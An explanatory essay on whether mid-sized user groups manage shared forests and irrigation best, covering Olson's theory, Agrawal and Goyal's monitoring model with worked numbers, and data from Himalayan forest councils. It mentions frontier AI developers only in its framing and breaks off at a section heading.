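# Do Mid-Sized User Groups Manage Forests and Irrigation Best? Group Size, Monitoring Costs and the Number of Frontier AI Developers

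## Why might the number of users matter to a shared forest or canal?

Common-pool resources, such as forests, irrigation canals and groundwater, are hard to close to outsiders, and one person's use leaves less for others. The economist Robert Wade (1986), in *The Management of Common Property Resources*, contrasts them with lighthouses and weather forecasts, which are just as hard to withhold but which no user can deplete. In much of the rural world, the people who depend on a common-pool resource also look after it, and since the 1960s social scientists have argued over whether the number of users affects how well they manage it. For a long time most expected small groups to do best, but field studies of forests in the Indian Himalayas later suggested that mid-sized groups do better than very small or very large ones. A similar question is whether the world would be safer with few or many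 frontier AI developers, the companies and laboratories that train AI models that are among the most capable of their time.

### A village forest and its guard

Bhagartola is a village of 70 households in the hills of Almora district, in what is now the Indian state of Uttarakhand. Its 63 hectares of community forest supply fodder, firewood, animal bedding and building timber. Since 1939 the village has had an elected council, called a *van panchayat*, to manage the forest. The political scientist Arun Agrawal studied this council and four others nearby in *Group Size and Successful Collective Action* (1998).

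The 70 households form a user group, meaning the people or households with the same rights and duties towards a resource, whether or not they have organised themselves. Group size is the number of members, normally counted in households. The forest is a common-pool resource because a load of branches that one family carries home is no longer available to the other 69, and because outsiders are hard to keep out. Only 11 of the about 25 villages in the same watershed have forest councils, and people from the other villages cut illegally in their neighbours' forests and in the state's.

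Rules about cutting and grazing do little unless somebody watches for offenders, so the council needs a guard. In the 1990s the council's budget came to about 3,800 rupees a year, or 54 rupees per household. Paying for a guard together is a form of collective action, in which members jointly provide something that benefits them all. But a household that keeps its 54 rupees lowers the budget by less than 2 per cent, so the guard still makes the rounds and the household still cuts its share of the grass. Enjoying the benefit of collective action without contributing to it is called free riding, and every household has the same reason to try it. Hiring a guard to stop villagers from overusing the forest therefore creates a similar temptation to let others pay the guard's wage.

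When more households share a forest, each gets a smaller share of the benefit from guarding it. Suppose that each rupee spent on guarding saves forest products worth five rupees, and that the households divide them equally. In a village of 70 households, a household that spends a rupee gets back about 0.07 rupees. In a village of ten, it gets back half a rupee, which is still a loss. In a village of four, it gets back 1.25 rupees, so it would gain by paying even if no other household did. By this arithmetic, each household in Bhagartola would lose money by paying for guarding, yet they paid year after year.

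### Olson's claim and the replies

The American economist Mancur Olson turned this kind of reasoning into a general theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) quotes his conclusion that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". The political scientists Amy Poteete and Elinor Ostrom, who worked on forest management, distinguish three claims here. The first is that a larger group is less likely to act at all, so a village of 200 households would more often have no guard than a village of 20. The second is that when a larger group does act, it provides less. The third is that it falls further short of the best level of provision, the point beyond which another month of guarding would cost the members more than it saved them.

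A larger group can provide more of a shared good than a smaller one and still fall further short of the best amount. Suppose 20 households pay for four months of guarding when six would be best, while 200 households with a bigger forest pay for eight months when 24 (two guards all year) would be best. The larger village provides twice as much guarding but falls 16 months short, compared with two for the smaller village. A researcher would conclude that Olson was wrong if she measured the total amount of guarding, but right if she measured the shortfall.

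Olson was most pessimistic about large groups. He defined a small group as one in which at least one member gains enough from the good to provide it alone. In an intermediate group, no member gains that much, but members notice whether any other member is contributing. In a large group, nobody notices if one member refuses to contribute. Olson made no definite prediction for intermediate groups, and Wade argues that peasant villages are mostly of this kind. Villagers face the same choice every season, can often see who cheats, and can agree on fines. If one villager refuses to pay for a guard this year, others may refuse too, leaving no guard to free ride on.

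Other replies to Olson concern the total that a group provides. John Chamberlin argued in 1974 that Olson's result depends on members having to divide the good among themselves. If each member can enjoy it in full, an extra member takes nothing from the rest, and although everyone may give a little less, the total goes up. Esteban and Ray added the burden of effort. If a household's burden grows with the square of the hours it gives, ten households that split 70 hours of patrolling bear 49 units of burden each and 490 together, whereas 70 households bear one unit each and 70 together. Esteban and Ray modeled groups competing for a prize and proved that if the burden rises at least this steeply, the larger group is more likely to win, even if its members must divide the whole prize. If the burden rises less steeply, the larger group keeps its advantage only if every member can enjoy a large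 enough part of the prize in full. They expect the burden to rise steeply for poor people, who tend to give time instead of money and cannot easily borrow. They had lobbying in mind, but Himalayan villages competing for scarce firewood fit the description fairly well.

A guarded forest provides both kinds of good, because members divide the firewood but all benefit when the guard deters thieves. It is therefore unclear from theory alone whether more households should help or hurt.

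### What counts as size, and what counts as success

Evidence from the field is hard to compare, partly because researchers have measured group size differently. Some count everyone who would benefit, while others count only those who contribute. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, Oliver and Marwell (1988) collected studies in which larger populations produced more collective action: the size of the Black population best predicted where riots broke out in the United States in the 1960s, and the size of the student body best predicted campus protests. Marwell had earlier suggested a reason. If one student in a hundred is willing to demonstrate and a demonstration needs 30 people, a college of 1,000 has only 10 willing students, while a college of 10,000 has 100. In such cases, the group that acts may be quite small even though the number of people who would benefit is large.

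Village population, a third measure, is imprecise because it includes children and people with no stake in the resource. A fourth, users per hectare, reflects pressure on the forest more than the difficulty of organising its users. A larger group can have fewer users per hectare. Tangnua, another village Agrawal studied, has 21 households on 11 hectares of council forest, or 1.9 per hectare. Bhagartola has more than three times as many households but only 1.1 per hectare.

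"Success" is not defined uniformly either. Agrawal (2002), in *Common Resources and Institutional Sustainability*, observes that most writers on the commons implicitly count institutions as successful if they last, restrain users and produce fair outcomes, and that few studies measure any of this rigorously. The five councils he studied show how much the choice of measure matters.

| Council | Households | Meetings a year | Annual budget (rupees) | Rupees per household | Tree biomass (cubic metres per hectare) |
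|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokhri | 10 | 2 | 300 | 30 | 179 |
| Tangnua | 21 | 4 | 500 | 24 | 166 |
| Kana | 25 | 4 | 670 | 27 | 116 and 149 (two sites) |
| Kotuli | 50 | 8 | 1,750 | 35 | 301 |
| Bhagartola | 70 | 12 | 3,800 | 54 | 205 |

Among these councils, budgets rise with each increase in village size, and the number of meetings never falls. Contributions per household fall at first and then rise. Tree biomass is highest in Kotuli, the second largest village, and the smallest village has denser forest than the next two. Natural conditions may explain part of this pattern, since Pokhri lies about 900 metres lower than Tangnua and Kana. The meeting counts suggest that larger groups do better, but it is harder to draw any conclusion from the forest data.

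Rule-breaking is even harder to observe. The minutes of the three smaller councils record no offences, while those of Kotuli and Bhagartola list offenders, dates and fines. But members of the smaller councils told Agrawal about rule-breaking they could not monitor, and he reads their clean records as a sign of lax supervision. He also distinguishes organising a group from achieving its purpose. Ten households may easily set up a village council but find it very hard to protect a forest with it.

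### Four possible patterns

Once a researcher has chosen measures of group size and success, the relationship between them can take several forms. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 10.

| Relationship | 10 households | 70 households | 300 households | Reasoning that would produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 9 | 6 | 2 | Free riding grows with every added member |
| Positive | 2 | 6 | 9 | More members bring more money and labour |
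| Flat | 6 | 6 | 6 | Size has no effect, or its effects cancel out |
| Curvilinear (inverted U) | 3 | 8 | 3 | Small groups lack means, and large ones are hard to coordinate |

In a curvilinear or inverted-U relationship, results improve with group size up to a point and worsen beyond it. A study can easily miss this pattern if it covers only part of the range of group sizes. If the last row were true, a researcher who visited only villages of 10 to 70 households would correctly find a positive relationship within that range, and one who visited only villages of 70 or more would correctly find a negative one.

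### How field researchers came to suspect a curve

By the 1990s most writers on shared resources expected larger groups to manage them less well. Baland and Platteau (1996), in *The twin issues of group size and homogeneity*, list small size among the conditions that field studies had stressed most. In a small group people know one another and see what the others do, and each bears more of the consequences of their own conduct. But Baland and Platteau noted that village feuds probably do more damage in a small group than in a large one, and they questioned what counted as small. Some irrigation specialists wanted groups much smaller than a village, made up of farmers with neighbouring fields along a canal.

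Wade disagreed, based on fieldwork in Andhra Pradesh in southern India that became the book *Village Republics* (1988). Wade's chapter in *Making the Commons Work* reports that, of 31 villages on one canal system, eight had created a council, a common fund, guards to keep animals off the crops, and "common irrigators" to share out the water. Another eleven had some of these and twelve had none. One of the well-organised villages, with just over 3,000 people, employed four crop guards for most of the year, more near harvest, and about twelve irrigators in the season when water ran short. Units smaller than the village mattered little, partly, Wade argues, because one set of guards can watch a whole village's fields more cheaply than many small groups of neighbours can each watch their own. Small villages also had free riders. In villages of 500 people or fewer, farmers often tried to pay the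 guards through individual contributions, but repeated refusals led them to raise money in other ways, such as selling herders the right to graze the stubble.

This evidence does not test the effect of group size, though the villages do suggest a reason why a group might be too small. Wade's main explanation for why some villages organised was the risk of losing crops, which was greatest near the tail end of the canals, and his list of favourable conditions still includes a small number of users.

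Agrawal found that the same reason applied in the Himalayas. The three smaller councils in his study never raised much more than 750 rupees a year, too little to guard a forest properly. They were also weaker in disputes with neighbouring villages, which could require a long court case or influence with officials. He rejected the alternative explanation that the two larger councils, Kotuli and Bhagartola, did better because they were decades older, since their records showed that they met often and made many rules from the start. That is a fair point, but five cases are too few to separate the effects of age and size when the two large councils are also the two oldest.

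Agrawal suspected that groups would lose the advantage of size once they grew large enough. He took the idea from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who argued in 1962 that the cost of coordinating people rises with their number, so medium-sized groups are the most likely to organise. His five councils could not show a decline because the largest had only 70 households. In a wider sample of 21 Himalayan villages, Agrawal and Goyal (1997), in *Group Size and Collective Action*, found that medium-sized villages were much better at providing monitoring than small or large ones.

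## Why would a mid-sized group guard a forest best?

Each household in Bhagartola would lose money by helping to hire a guard if its only return were its own share of the extra protection. But a council can punish a household that refuses to pay. If the household could lose access to the forest, it has to weigh the charge against everything it takes from the forest in a year. Agrawal and Goyal (1997; published in a journal in 2001) built a model around this choice after finding that the medium-sized villages in their Himalayan sample monitored best.

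Agrawal and Goyal attribute the advantage of mid-sized groups to two properties of guarding. It is lumpy, meaning that it is useless below some minimum amount, as when a guard works too few months to deter anyone. It is also imperfectly excludable, meaning that a group cannot fully keep people who do not contribute from using the resource. Agrawal and Goyal assume that exclusion weakens as the group grows. Lumpiness makes guarding too expensive for a small village, while weak exclusion gives households in a large village too little reason to pay.

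### When a household would pay

In the model, a village has n identical households and a council. The council announces an amount of monitoring, m, such as how many months a year a guard will work, and a charge for each household, c(m, n). The charge depends on m because more guarding costs more, and on n because the households split the bill. A household with access to the guarded forest takes products worth r a year. A household that refuses to pay may still use the forest, but with probability p the council keeps it out and it gets nothing.

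A household that pays ends the year with r − c. One that refuses can expect (1 − p)r on average. Paying is at least as good as refusing when

r − c ≥ (1 − p)r

Subtracting r from both sides and changing the signs gives

p·r ≥ c, or equivalently c/p ≤ r

The left side of p·r ≥ c is what a household can expect to lose by refusing to pay. Suppose the forest is worth 50 rupees a year to a household, the charge is 20 rupees, and the council catches and excludes half of those who refuse. Paying leaves the household with 30 rupees and refusing leaves it with 25 on average, so it pays. If the council could exclude only three in ten, refusing would leave it with 35 rupees on average, and it would refuse.

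This calculation assumes that the other households pay and that the guard is at work. If nobody else pays, there is no guard and no risk of exclusion, so a household has no reason to pay either. The condition therefore shows whether a village in which everyone pays can stay that way, but not how everyone came to pay in the first place.

### Why small villages fail

Proposition 1 of the model is that a village below some minimum size cannot fund even the smallest useful amount of guarding. To prove it, let K be the cost of that amount. Each of the n households would have to pay K/n, and more for any larger amount. Since p cannot exceed 1, no household will pay more than r. So when n is smaller than K/r, each household's share is greater than r, and the households will not pay for any useful amount of guarding.

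The proof depends on guarding being lumpy, meaning that a group has to buy a minimum amount for it to work. If each week of guarding gave a week's worth of protection, five households could buy a few weeks and there would be no minimum group size.

It also depends on r being the same in villages of every size. Suppose instead that all villages had equally productive forests, with a total yield of R. A household would then take out R/n, and the condition p·r ≥ c would become p·R/n ≥ K/n, or p·R ≥ K. The number of households would then matter only through p, which is highest in the smallest villages, so small villages would be the most likely to have a guard. Proposition 1 therefore requires larger villages to have larger forests. Bhagartola does have more council forest per household than the much smaller Tangnua, which is consistent with the model, but two villages are too few to test it.

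### Why large villages fail

Proposition 2 is that above some group size nobody pays, however much guarding the council proposes. It needs the assumptions that c/p grows without limit as households join, even for the smallest useful amount of guarding, and that extra guarding never lowers c/p. By the first assumption, c/p for the smallest useful amount stays above r beyond some size. By the second, it is also above r for every larger amount, so no level of guarding gives households a reason to pay.

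The ratio c/p can grow because the charge rises or because the chance of exclusion falls. Agrawal and Goyal expect the cost of guarding to rise faster than the number of users, partly because users can work together. One person can cut branches while another looks out for the guard. Thirty people can form 435 different pairs (30 × 29 / 2), and 60 people can form 1,770. Doubling the number of people roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so if the cost of guarding rose in proportion to the number of pairs, the charge per person would roughly double. A guard in a large village also has more people to recognize and usually more ground to cover.

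The number of possible teams probably overstates how hard guarding is, because most pairs of villagers never steal together and a guard watches the forest, however many pairs there are. If each villager steals on two days a year, alone or with a friend, a village twice as large has about twice as many thefts. The cost of guarding would then rise in proportion to the number of households, and the charge per household would stay the same. In that case, large villages could fail only if the chance of exclusion fell as villages grew.

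### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the smallest useful amount of guarding costs 800 rupees a year, whatever the village's size. This is a little more than the three smallest councils in Agrawal's study could raise. Let r be 50 rupees, and let the chance of excluding a household that refuses be p = exp(−n/60), so that exclusion is likely in a small village and rare in a large one.

| Households | Charge per household (rupees) | Chance of exclusion | Expected loss from refusing (rupees) | Does it pay to contribute? |
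|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.0 | 85% | 42.3 | No |
| 24 | 33.3 | 67% | 33.5 | Yes, barely |
| 60 | 13.3 | 37% | 18.4 | Yes |
| 121 | 6.6 | 13% | 6.7 | Yes, barely |
| 200 | 4.0 | 4% | 1.8 | No |

Contributing is worthwhile in villages of about 24 to 121 households. Smaller and larger villages fail for different reasons. In the village of ten, each household would be charged more than the forest is worth to it, so the villagers would be right not to hire a guard. In the village of 200, each household could pay four rupees for the guard and get 50 rupees' worth of forest products, but refusing is so safe that nobody pays.

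The limits move a long way when the numbers change.

| Cost of guarding (rupees) | Chance of exclusion | Villages in which it pays to contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | exp(−n/60) | 24 to 121 households |
| 400 | exp(−n/60) | 10 to 190 households |
| 1,200 | exp(−n/60) | None |
| 800 | exp(−n/120), falling half as fast | 19 to 380 households |
| 800 | exp(−n/30), falling twice as fast | None |

What counts as "medium" therefore depends on the cost of guarding. A village of 150 households is too large if guarding costs 800 rupees but well within the limits if it costs 400. The two propositions show that very small and very large villages fail, but not that some size in between will work. If guarding costs 1,200 rupees, every size fails.

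The best size within the range depends on the measure. Payments are most secure at about 45 households, where the expected loss from refusing to pay exceeds the charge by the most. But the amount a paying household keeps, r − c, grows with every household that joins, from 17 rupees in a village of 24 to 37 in a village of 60 and 43 in a village of 121. At 122 households, payment breaks down and the village loses its guard, so by this measure results improve up to the limit and then collapse. Data from many villages could still show a smoother curve, because each village has its own costs and therefore its own limit.

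The example assumes that guarding costs the same in a village of any size. If it instead cost one rupee for every possible pair of households once there were more than 800 pairs, the upper limit would drop from 121 households to 46.

### More guards for more households

Proposition 2 nearly restates its assumptions. Households pay only if c/p is no greater than r, so if c/p grows without limit as the village grows, and more guards never lower it, large villages must fail. The proposition's usefulness therefore depends on whether those assumptions are true of real forests.

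The assumption about extra guards is the more doubtful one. In the example, a village of 200 households with one guard can exclude only 4 per cent of those who refuse to pay. Three guards would cost 2,400 rupees, or 12 rupees per household. If they raised the chance of exclusion to 37 per cent, the level in a village of 60, refusing would cost a household 18 rupees on average, so paying would be worthwhile again. Larger groups do sometimes hire several guards, as Wade's village of 3,000 people did.

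Agrawal and Goyal claim only that their assumptions are sufficient for the model to match a pattern they had already observed. The model shows that lumpiness and weak exclusion could produce the curve. But because they chose the conditions to fit the villages, the match is not further evidence that these properties did produce it.

### Households that differ

Assuming that all households are alike makes it easier to isolate the effect of group size. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, make the same assumption for this reason, but their model has no council and no exclusion. The group gets the good only if at least k members contribute, and contributors lose their money if too few others contribute. They study the best stable outcome in which every member contributes with the same probability, and prove that once the group has k members,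 each additional member lowers its chance of getting the good.

Suppose that two contributors are enough and that contributing costs a fifth of what the good is worth to each member. The equations then give a 96 per cent chance of success in a group of three, 91 per cent in a group of four and 79 per cent in a group of ten. As the group grows further, the chance levels off at about 72 per cent. If contributing cost more than about 37 per cent of the benefit, the chance would instead drop to zero beyond some size. Lumpiness alone can therefore make the best group size equal to the number of contributors required, but the chance of success falls only mildly in larger groups when the cost of contributing is low.

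Differences between members can remove even this mild decline. In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) study a similar group in which members have different costs of contributing, known only to themselves. A few members can contribute at almost no cost, and a larger group has more of them. Battaglini and Palfrey prove that, even without organisation, the chance of success approaches certainty as the group grows, provided that the number of contributors needed grows more slowly than n^(2/3). If that number grows faster, success becomes impossible beyond some group size.

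At the borderline rate, a village that grew eightfold, from 27 to 216 households, would need four times as many contributors. The cost of a single guard would rise more slowly than that, but a cost that tracked the number of possible harvesting teams would rise far faster. Whether we should expect large villages to fail therefore depends heavily on how many paying households it takes to fund adequate guarding in villages of different sizes, which researchers could measure in the field.

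Differences in how much households use the forest can also make matters worse. In the example, a village of 100 households pays 8 rupees per household for guarding, and a household that refuses has a 19 per cent chance of exclusion. If the forest is worth 50 rupees to every household, refusing costs 9.4 rupees on average, so all of them pay. Now suppose the forest is worth 80 rupees to half of them and 20 to the rest. Those who gain 20 rupees lose only 3.8 on average by refusing, so they stop paying. The other 50 would then have to pay 16 rupees each, but refusing costs them only 15.1 on average, so they stop too. The council could prevent this by charging the heavier users 12.8 rupees each and the others 3.2.

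In a small village, one family with many cattle might gain so much from guarding that it would hire the guard at its own expense. Olson considered this the most favourable case, but such a family may not help to discipline the others. In *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, Reuben and Riedl ran experiments with groups in which some members gained by providing the good themselves. Punishment raised contributions less in these groups than in ordinary ones, and members aimed it less at the worst free riders.

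### Where the council comes from

Agrawal and Goyal assume the council already exists. This fits their sample, since all 21 villages already monitored their forests collectively. But somebody has to call the meetings, keep the accounts and confront offenders, and every household would prefer somebody else to do it.

A council that cannot punish its members is limited in what it can achieve. Battaglini and Palfrey describe a community of ten that needs three members to give up an afternoon. Success is worth 0.5 to each member, and each values their afternoon at between 0 and 1. If the organisers draw three names at random, everybody should welcome the plan beforehand, because each member's expected loss is at most 0.3. But a member who values their afternoon at more than 0.5 will refuse if drawn. In a forest village, the threat of exclusion gives such a member a reason to comply.

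Battaglini and Palfrey find that a purely voluntary organisation can still do well. The organisation asks who is willing to help and, if there are enough volunteers, picks the required number at random. Otherwise it tells everyone to stay at home, so that no effort is wasted. Those picked have good reason to turn up, because the plan fails if any of them stays away. This can work for groups of thousands, even where an unorganised group of the same size would have no chance. In extremely large groups, it does no better than having no organisation, and only coercion works.

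That is encouraging for a village of a few hundred households, provided that it has an organisation. When Battaglini and Palfrey let members decide whether to form one, they found that the benefit per member has to exceed a threshold that rises with group size. If the forest model included forming the council, large villages would therefore probably do worse, even though a council can help them considerably once it exists.

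### Neighbours as guards and money from outside

The model covers only third-party monitoring, in which a hired or appointed guard watches for rule-breaking, a limit stated in the subtitle of the 2001 version. In many places the users watch one another instead, which is called mutual monitoring. This can help a small village because it requires no wage. Ten households that could never raise 800 rupees for a guard might take turns walking through the forest. In a large village, whether mutual monitoring helps depends on how much the users can see.

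Carpenter (2006), in *Punishing free-riders*, tested the effect of group size in an experiment with 735 participants in groups of five or ten. Participants decided how much money to put into a common fund and could then pay to reduce the earnings of others in their group. Depending on the condition, they could see what all, half or only one of the other members had contributed. Groups of ten contributed no less than groups of five. Each person in the larger groups spent about 2.5 experimental francs less on punishment, a large drop given the average of 2.8, but each free rider also had more people watching.

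How much of the group participants could see mattered more than group size. Contributions were nearly as high when they could see half of their group as when they could see all of it. When they could see only one other member, contributions were no higher than in groups without punishment. In a related model of team production, Carpenter explains mutual monitoring by some members' willingness to punish shirkers at their own expense, which does not require a small group. These results suggest that a large village might manage without a guard if its forest paths are in plain view. They are less useful for a village of 200 households with a remote forest. A group of ten is also only as large as the smallest village that Agrawal studied.

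Rules can also make watching profitable. For centuries, villages in the Alps let any user inspect another at the inspector's own expense and keep the fine if they found a violation. Casari and Plott (2003), in *Decentralized management of common property resources*, tested these rules in experiments and found that they made the use of a shared resource considerably more efficient. This system avoids the problem of lumpiness, because users can carry out one inspection at a time and the village pays no wage. It may also suit large groups, where there are more offenders to catch, as long as inspectors can recognise them and someone can enforce the fines.

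But small villages cannot always rely on mutual monitoring. Agrawal's three smaller councils could not keep track of rule-breaking even with so few households to watch. People from other villages, who had no obligations to the council, may have been part of the problem.

The model also assumes that households pay the full cost of guarding. If the government paid half of the 800 rupees in the example, the range would widen from 24–121 households to 10–190, just as it would if guarding became cheaper. If it paid the whole amount, the number of households would no longer matter. A partial grant is more useful to small villages, whose difficulty is the cost. In a village of 200 households, a grant of 400 rupees would cut the charge to 2 rupees, but a household would still lose only 1.8 rupees by refusing to pay. Villages can also raise money without charging each household, as some of the villages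 Wade studied did by selling grazing rights.

### The same curve from other causes

A mid-sized optimum can also arise without guards or exclusion. Wang and Zudenkova (2014), in *A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods*, derive one from repeated dealings alone. In their model, each member can contribute in some periods but not others. Those who can contribute do so to keep cooperation going, because they may need the others' help later. A lone member has nobody to rely on, and in a very large group somebody else will almost certainly contribute, so shirking is unlikely to have consequences. So if cooperation is possible at all, it is possible only in a group of intermediate size.

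One of their examples is a group of intelligence services that share warnings. Suppose each service has a one in five chance of learning something useful each month, and the information is worth 10 to every service that lacks it. Suppose also that the services value next month at 95 per cent of this month and stop sharing for good after any month in which nobody shares. The highest cost at which they would keep sharing is then about 1.5 in a group of two, 5 in a group of eight and 1.7 in a group of twenty.

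Researchers at the Wolong nature reserve in China attribute a similar curve to free riding and enforcement within groups of households, so a curve in field data would not by itself confirm Agrawal and Goyal's explanation. Finding small villages that cannot afford a useful season of guarding, and large ones where households refuse to pay but keep using the forest, would be more direct evidence.

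## What did the study of 28 Himalayan forest councils find?

Agrawal and Goyal built their model to explain data from Kumaon, the hill region that includes Bhagartola. The version they published in 2001 covers 28 forest councils. Those with 31 to 100 households met most often and raised the most money for protecting their forests, both in total and per household. The evidence that smaller councils did worse is fairly good, since it comes from comparing 25 councils, but only three councils provide the evidence that larger ones did worse.

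### The councils and their powers

Between 1840 and 1917, the British colonial government took control of forests covering more than 60 per cent of the Kumaon region and restricted grazing and cutting in them. Residents protested for years, often violently, until the government appointed a committee, which heard more than 5,000 witnesses. In 1931 the government passed a law that allowed villages to form councils and take back part of the forest. In *How do Local Institutions Mediate Market and Population Pressures on Resources?*, Agrawal and Yadama (1997) count 2,977 councils in Kumaon's three districts, which together hold more than a third of the forest. Most have between 25 and 250 hectares.

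Under the 1931 rules, any two residents could propose a council, and the villagers elected three to nine members for three years. Amendments in 1976 required a third of the villagers to back the proposal and lengthened the term to five years. Under both sets of rules, councils could charge villagers for fodder, grazing and firewood, impound stray animals, confiscate axes and sickles, and suspend the rights of persistent offenders. Suspending rights corresponds to exclusion in Agrawal and Goyal's model.

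The councils' power to fine was weak from the start. In 1931 a council could fine an offender up to 5 rupees and had to go to court for anything more. The 1976 amendments raised the limits but required consent, from the offender for fines up to 50 rupees and from the Deputy Commissioner, who runs the district administration, for fines up to 500. If an offender refused, the council could sue or ask a revenue official for help, but Agrawal found that most of these officials gave priority to collecting taxes and keeping order.

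He also asked 30 council heads to list their four most important problems. Of the 97 problems they named, 44 concerned rule-breaking and monitoring, 31 a lack of money and 22 a lack of support from officials. These answers complicate the model, in which the chance of exclusion falls as a village grows. If exclusion depends on winning a court case or persuading an official, a village of 70 households may manage it better than a village of ten, because it can raise more money and has more influence. The chance of exclusion might then rise with size at first and fall only later, if at all.

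Councils could not easily pay for guards by selling forest products to outsiders. Under the 1976 rules, if a council sold 1,000 rupees' worth of resin, the Forest Department first took 100 rupees for administration. Of the remaining 900, the district council received 180 and the Forest Department another 360 for developing council forests. The village council could spend the last 360, but only on public works that the Deputy Commissioner approved. The council kept more control over the money its own villagers paid, so its protection budget is a reasonable sign of how much they were willing to do together.

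A guard cost about 200 rupees a month in the early 1990s. Guarding mattered most in the four winter months, so the smallest useful budget was about 800 rupees a year. Under Agrawal and Goyal's lumpiness assumption, a council with 400 rupees, enough for half the winter, gets little or nothing for its money.

### The 28 councils

Agrawal and Goyal used fieldwork from the early 1990s on councils selected at random in the three districts. The user groups ranged from 10 to 175 households. For each council they recorded the number of meetings a year, the annual budget for protection and the contribution per household. Averaging the figures they list for the individual councils gives this comparison:

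| Households | Councils | Meetings a year | Protection budget (rupees a year) | Rupees per household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or fewer | 10 | 3.9 | 219 | 10.9 |
| 31 to 100 | 15 | 6.4 | 2,081 | 31.8 |
| More than 100 | 3 | 3.0 | 850 | 5.6 |

The budget figures cover nine of the ten small councils. On average, a small council could pay a guard for about one month, and a medium-sized one for more than ten months. The small and large councils met, on average, slightly less often than the 1976 rules required, which was at least once every three months.

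The medium-sized villages raised more than nine times as much as the small ones, with only roughly three times as many households, because each household also gave nearly three times as much. Households in the small villages may have given less because they saw little point in paying towards a guard who would leave before the winter was half over. The medium-sized villages may also have had better forests, which would have given their households more to protect.

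The large councils fit the model less well. In the model, a village that is too large raises nothing and has no guard. The three large councils raised 850 rupees on average, enough to pay one guard through the winter, though their households gave only about a sixth as much as those in medium-sized villages. One guard may have been too few for their forests, in which case the councils were underfunded but had not collapsed.

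Agrawal and Goyal are inconsistent about how many councils could afford a guard for the winter. They write that eight passed the critical budget, but their own list shows 13 of the 27 councils with budget data having more than 800 rupees. The discrepancy doesn't affect the averages in the table above, but it matters for the model, because the minimum budget is supposed to hold small councils back. On either count, most councils fell short of the minimum and still collected money. They would have had little reason to do so if a smaller sum bought no protection. They may have made up the difference with voluntary patrols.

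### The earlier five councils

Agrawal's study of five councils shows only the rising part of the pattern. Its contributions per household also vary less, and even the three small councils raised at least 24 rupees per household. These figures are not directly comparable with the later study's, because they cover the whole annual budget and the later ones cover protection budgets. Even so, the five-council figures suggest that households in small villages may be more willing to contribute than the average of 10.9 rupees implies.

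Agrawal suggested that governments encourage very small groups to join together, since small councils could not afford guards. The combined budget of Pokhri, Tangnua and Kana, the three smallest of the five, was 1,470 rupees, enough to pay a guard for about seven months. But the villages are more than six kilometres apart and a guard in one forest cannot see into the next, so adding households helps to pay for a guard only if they share a forest that one guard can cover.

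Agrawal thought Himalayan villages were unlikely to grow so large that coordination became extremely difficult. Most had fewer than 200 households, and the shortage of water and farmland in steep country limited their growth. The low figures for the three councils with 101 to 175 households are therefore surprising. Either coordination becomes difficult in smaller groups than he expected, or those councils had other problems.

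### How much three councils can show

Random selection prevents a researcher from picking convenient cases, but three randomly chosen councils may still be unrepresentative. If the draw had included a fourth large council with 150 households, each contributing 31.8 rupees, the average in medium-sized villages, its budget would have been 4,770 rupees. This would have raised the average budget of the large councils from 850 rupees to 1,830, close to the 2,081 of the medium-sized ones. The average contribution per household would have more than doubled, to about 12 rupees, slightly above that of the small councils. One more council could therefore have removed most of the decline in total budgets from medium-sized to large councils, but not the decline in contributions per household.

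Moving the dividing line does not help much, because only five of the 28 councils had more than 80 households. An earlier version of the study, *Group Size and Collective Action*, reported the same pattern in 21 villages, but it is not independent support, because those villages are probably among the 28.

Agrawal and Goyal did not run a regression, which would have estimated the effect of group size while holding other differences between villages constant. They do answer two objections. One is that good or bad management might have determined group size, a problem known as endogenous group size. If well-run forests attracted new households and badly run ones drove them away, a researcher could mistake the effect of management on size for an effect of size on management. Agrawal and Goyal reply that the size of these groups was set historically. Villagers were born into their groups and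 did not choose a council to join, which is true of few irrigation groups or clubs and is a strong point in favour of the study.

Migration weakens this defence a little. Agrawal and Yadama report that many people had left the hills for the plains, so a council's formal membership could differ from the number of households still present. If a council listed 150 households but 50 had moved away, dividing its budget by 150 would understate the average contribution of the remaining households. The error would distort the comparison most if large villages had lost a bigger share of their people than small ones.

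The other objection is that households in mid-sized villages might have had more forest each, and so more reason to protect it. Agrawal and Goyal report that controlling for forest area per household made little difference, which makes the contrast between the small and medium-sized councils more convincing. But with only three large councils, it is hardly possible to separate the effect of size from those of forest area, council age or distance to a road.

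The sample also leaves out villages that never formed a council. In the watershed where Agrawal studied five councils, about 14 of 25 villages had none. If very small and very large villages were less likely to form a council, the ones in the sample would be the more capable groups of their size, and the true curve would be steeper than the one in the table, whereas it would be flatter if mid-sized villages often failed to organise.

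### From effort to forest condition

Meetings, budgets and contributions measure what villagers put in, but not whether the forest benefits, and even measuring the trees may not settle that. Agrawal found the densest forests in the two larger of his five villages. But the three smaller villages had formed their councils only between 1988 and 1991, and most of the trees were older than the councils meant to protect them. He warned that the state of these villages' forests at the time of his fieldwork could not be attributed entirely to how the councils had worked.

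The five councils' budgets work out to about 15 rupees per hectare of forest in Pokhri, 45 in Tangnua, 27 in Kana, 50 in Kotuli and 60 in Bhagartola. Tangnua, with 21 households, spent nearly as much per hectare as Kotuli, with 50 households. A small village's low total budget overstates its disadvantage if a few patrols are enough for a small forest. But if any forest, whatever its size, needs a guard for the whole winter, the total budget is the better measure.

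Agrawal and Yadama used a much larger sample to relate effort to forest condition. They posted a two-page questionnaire to the heads of 600 randomly selected councils in Almora and Pithoragarh. The post office returned 142 as undeliverable, and 313 heads replied, 279 of them with complete answers. The heads reported how many months a guard had worked, how often the council had met and whether the community forest was in good or bad condition. They rated 139 forests good and 140 bad.

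The number of months a guard had worked was by far the best predictor of good forest condition. The number of meetings made no detectable difference once Agrawal and Yadama accounted for guarding. They explain that guards create a need for meetings, because the council has to decide what to do about the offenders the guards report. This makes the budget the most informative of the three measures in the study of 28 councils, and the number of meetings the least informative.

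The link between guarding and forest condition is probably weaker than it appears in the survey. The same person reported both, and a council head may have been inclined to call the forest good if the council had paid for a guard all year. Villagers may also spend more on guarding a forest that is already worth protecting.

### No overall effect among 279 councils

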